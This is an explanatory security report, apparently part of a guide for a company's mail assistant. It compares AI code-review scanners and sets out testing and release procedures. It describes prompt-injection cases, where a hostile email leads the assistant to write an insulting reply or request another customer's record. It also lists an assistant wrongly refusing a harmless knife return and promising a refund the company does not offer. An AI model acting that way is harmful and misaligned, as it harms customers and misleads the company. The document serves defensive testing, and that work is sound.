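Companies now sell agents that read a proposed code change and report security flaws before it is merged. The best independent test, from the University of Illinois, is *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They collected 265 real changes that had introduced a flaw into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and gave each change to eight models, along with the repository but no hint about the flaw.

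Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were close behind Grok, with no significant differences among the four. Progress is fast. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. The projects are systems software in C, C++ and Rust, so the results may not apply to an application like the mail assistant.

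In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong fault. A scoring method like ClawAudit's would have counted these as detections and raised the average recall from 63% to about 88%. A developer who fixed only the fault described would leave the real one in place.

In about three quarters of the reviews of code where the flaw was already fixed, the models still reported a problem in a file that had contained it. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws, and the study didn't measure precision. But a rule that blocked a merge on any finding would have blocked most of the repaired changes too.

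Products built for security review had mixed results. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points compared with OpenAI's general coding tool, at about five times the cost. Anthropic's Defending Code setup raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the cost.

Airbnb's test is closer to ordinary business software. Airbnb gave three older models either the code change that introduced a flaw or the whole repository just before the flaw was fixed.

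| Model | Found when reviewing the change (40 flaws) | Found when searching the repository (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The models rank differently on the two tasks, so a company should test a scanner on the task it will perform. The samples are small, though, and only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in reviewing changes is statistically clear. The repository search also began with a list of modified files, which may have pointed the models towards the flaw.

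Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no problems on 12 of the 40 changes. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that these were mostly small changes, such as a one-line parameter or a configuration edit. Some of the riskiest changes to the mail assistant would be just as small, such as a new model name or one more tool in a list.

The most detailed figures on repeatability come from Snyk, which sells a rule-based scanner and so has an interest in the result. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. Of the 158 Claude findings that Snyk's scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the other 161 appeared in only one. Snyk's scanner scored 100% because the benchmark used its output as the answer key.

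Two of those other findings show that repeatability does not guarantee correctness. All 25 runs on one application reported SQL injection in a function that printed the query instead of sending it to a database. All 25 runs on another application reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

### Comparing the three kinds of scanner

Hybrid scanners such as TaintP2X use rules to find candidate paths and a model to check them. The model-based checks nearly doubled TaintP2X's precision but also removed some real flaws from the results.

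| | Rule-based | Hybrid | Language-model-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same code and rules, same result | The path search repeats, but the model's judgements may change | Well-known flaws are fairly stable, other reports often aren't |
| Cost | Usually little computing, but people have to write and tune rules | Depends on how many candidates the model reads | From $0.02 to $5 per change in the Illinois test |
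| Explanation | A path through the code that a developer can check | The path, plus the model's reason for keeping or dropping it | Easy to read, but may describe the wrong fault |
| Coverage | Only patterns that somebody wrote down | Can include unfamiliar wrappers and checks | Can include faults with no rule, but may stop after one of several similar ones |

Scanning can be slow with or without a language model. On the full OpenClaw repository, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries each failed to finish within four hours. Running a small model on one's own computer avoids fees but can be slow. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that three such models took 10 to 12 hours to read 224 files, and that many of their findings were false alarms.

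The best reason to add a model to a scanner is coverage. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free version of Semgrep found none of four known flaws in website plugins, while a language-model approach found three, though not reliably. For the mail assistant, it makes sense to let well-tested rules block a merge and to post the model's findings as comments. A model-driven scanner's results can also change when the provider updates the model, so the team should rerun the test set after each update.

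### Repaired by the model, or dormant?

Some vulnerabilities disappear without anyone changing the code. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection vulnerability in OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. The researchers attribute the other failures to the models' safety training, but they don't test that explanation or say how many vulnerabilities they tried. Some attempts could also have failed by chance or because the setup differed from the one in the original report.

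If safety training is the reason, one can argue that the training fixed the flaws. An attack that needs the model's cooperation is harmless as long as the model refuses, and some attacks have no other fix. For example, if a hostile email makes the mail assistant write an insulting reply, the code can do little except hold the reply for approval.

One can also argue that the flaws are dormant. The program may still run a dangerous command if it receives one, but no longer receive any. The flaws could return when the company switches to a cheaper model, when a gateway sends requests to a backup model, or when an attacker finds better wording.

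A simple test can settle the matter for flaws that end in an action:

1. Replace the model with a stub, a few lines of code that always return the same reply.
2. Make the stub return the harmful output, such as a request for another customer's record.
3. Run the program with test data and see whether it carries out the request.

If it does, the flaw is dormant. If the program refuses, the code's defence works whatever the model does. Because the test doesn't involve a model, it takes few resources and gives the same result every time. For flows 4 and 5, the team should treat every flaw that fails this test as open, even if no current model can be made to trigger it.

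For the remaining flaws, the model is the defence, and the team should record that. A status such as "blocked by the model" is more accurate than "fixed", and should include the model's name, version and the test date. These records also give the team a list of attacks to repeat before changing models.

If an attack fails in all of n independent test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 300 failures, that upper limit is about 1%, which may still be too high if an attacker can keep sending emails.

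### Failures that leave no trace in the code

A scanner can't detect some failures because no line of code is faulty. Green and Shah list misinformation among the risks that Datadog's scanner covers, but their example is a program that shows model output without a disclaimer. A scanner can check for a disclaimer but can't determine whether the model's future answer about a parcel will be true.

The team has to look for these failures by running the application, first with test cases and then by monitoring real use:

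| Failure | Example | Test before release | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | The assistant writes that a parcel has arrived when it is still in transit | Ask questions whose answers are in a test database | Compare dates and order numbers in replies with the database |
| Unnecessary refusal | The assistant won't help a customer return a kitchen knife | Send harmless requests that contain alarming words | Track refusals and customers who have to write again |
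| Policy breach over several turns | After five friendly emails, the assistant promises a refund the company doesn't offer | Run scripted conversations and check every reply | Review whole threads as well as single replies |
| Overreliance | An employee approves drafts without reading them | Put known mistakes into practice drafts and count how many get through | Track how quickly employees approve drafts and how often they edit them |

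Each test needs repeated runs and a pass mark chosen in advance. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran every hostile prompt three times, which is enough to reveal frequent failures but not rare ones. The pass mark should depend on how much harm a failure would cause. The company might accept one unnecessary refusal in 100 harmless requests, but it shouldn't accept a single promise of a refund it doesn't offer.

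Checking thousands of replies usually requires another model as a judge, which also makes mistakes. In the Illinois study, two models judging the same reports agreed 96.9% of the time. When Yang and colleagues checked 25 of the disagreements by hand, they agreed with their main judge in 21. A person should review a sample of the verdicts, including some where the judge found nothing wrong.

Overreliance differs from the others because the fault lies in how people use the assistant. A better model can make overreliance worse, because an employee who has seen 500 correct drafts in a row is less likely to notice a mistake in the next one.

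### A release procedure

A rule should block merges only after it has shown high precision on the company's own code, for instance at least 80% of its last 50 alarms. For the mail assistant, the following should block a merge:

- untrusted text enters a system prompt or tool description;
- model output becomes code or part of a database command without an approved guard;
- the model chooses whose record to read or who receives an email;
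- a field that isn't on the allowlist goes to a provider or a log;
- the program carries out a harmful request from the stub;
- a model call or tool is missing from the inventory.

A named person can approve an exception, with a reason and an expiry date.

The following need human review but shouldn't block a merge automatically:

- alarms from rules with lower precision;
- findings from a language model;
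- changes to a guard, an allowlist or a scanner rule;
- a sample of the alarms that a hybrid scanner removed;
- scans that timed out or failed, because an unfinished scan is not a clean one.

Some changes also require the team to go back to the threat model, even if every scan is clean:

| Change | What to repeat | New threat model? |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | Run-time tests and all attacks marked "blocked by the model" | Only if the new version gets more data, tools or freedom to act |
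| New provider or gateway route | The same tests, plus the check of permitted fields and storage periods | Yes, for flow 3 |
| New wording in a prompt | Run-time tests | Only if the model's task changes |
| New placeholder in a prompt | Scans and run-time tests | Yes, for the data that fills it |
| New tool, MCP server or wider permission | Scans, stub tests and the review of tool pairs | Yes |
| Removal of a human approval step | Stub tests and run-time tests | Yes |
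| New scanner version, or a new model inside the scanner | The test set of vulnerable and fixed code | No |

Several of these changes can happen without a merge, for instance when a provider updates a model or an administrator edits the gateway's settings. So the team should also run the tests on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and send the results to someone authorized to switch the assistant off.
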